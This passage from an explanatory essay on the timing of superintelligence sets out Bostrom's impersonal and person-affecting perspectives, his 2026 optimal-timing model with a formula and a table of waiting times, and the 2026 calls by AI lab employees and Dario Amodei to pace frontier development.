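Bostrom reached these verdicts from the impersonal perspective, on which it is good to bring new happy people into existence, so an existential catastrophe destroys an immense amount of value. The person-affecting perspective counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever is decided. Almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless something changes. A successful superintelligence could probably extend their lives indefinitely, so they have much more reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks this perspective favours faster progress in hardware and emulation, even where the impersonal one opposes it.

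From the impersonal perspective, the relevant state risk is the chance that everyone dies, which may be small in any year. For people now alive, ordinary death is also a state risk, and a much larger one. A thirty-year delay might matter very little from the impersonal perspective, but most people who are now eighty would die before it ended.

The person-affecting case for speed weakens if life improves in other ways. According to the reading group notes in *Superintelligence 27*, people who expect very long lives anyway should again fear an existential catastrophe, because they would have far more to lose.

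### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

Bostrom returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time using only the person-affecting perspective. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. The longer figure is what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

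(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The more useful model lets people wait while safety improves. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which it shrinks, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400). The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. The table sets r at 5% a year and compares Bostrom's formula with the earlier impersonal calculation, which used a background risk of 0.1% a year.

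| Risk of catastrophe today | Best wait, impersonal | Best wait, people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 years | None |
| 20% | 46 years | None |
| 50% | 65 years | 9 years |
| 80% | 74 years | 18 years |

The two columns use the same estimates of how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly it becomes safer. They differ only in what counts as a loss from waiting.

Bostrom makes the model more realistic by letting people value later years less, prefer better years and dislike gambling with their lives. These changes shift the waiting times but keep the same overall pattern. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting gains little if it barely improves. The old, sick and poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off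 usually shortens the wait.

He then separates the time until somebody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he leaves loosely defined, from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to pause for months or a few years at that point, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is in tension with the 2014 book, where he expected experiments to contribute little to the control problem. If researchers can do most of the learning only once the system exists, decades of delay beforehand would improve safety less than the book implies, on either perspective. The advice to move swiftly until then, by contrast, relies heavily on the deaths that delay would cause.

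A badly managed pause could also do harm. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. If hardware kept improving, the end of the pause could bring a more explosive advance, the overhang problem again. A temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its own lead on precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months.

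The paper does not show that Bostrom has abandoned his 2014 position, which already held that the person-affecting perspective favours speed. In a post introducing the paper, he says he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too but left it for later work that "might never get done". In a comment under the paper that appears to be his, he adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the paper, in *Full speed ahead*, as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models imply no particular policy, but several of them favour launching earlier than would happen by default, so Häggström has some grounds for his reading.

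### The 2026 calls to pace development

AI developers have since taken up the timing question. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that society may need "the option to buy time" if automated AI research outruns people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but did not ask for an immediate one. Their reason, quoted by Fortune (2026), was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He believed that even an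 extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, the assumption Bostrom questioned in 2014. Amodei also stresses the diseases AI might cure, so he gives weight to both perspectives. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own standard of care is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an extra year or two may lower the risk by much less than Amodei hopes.
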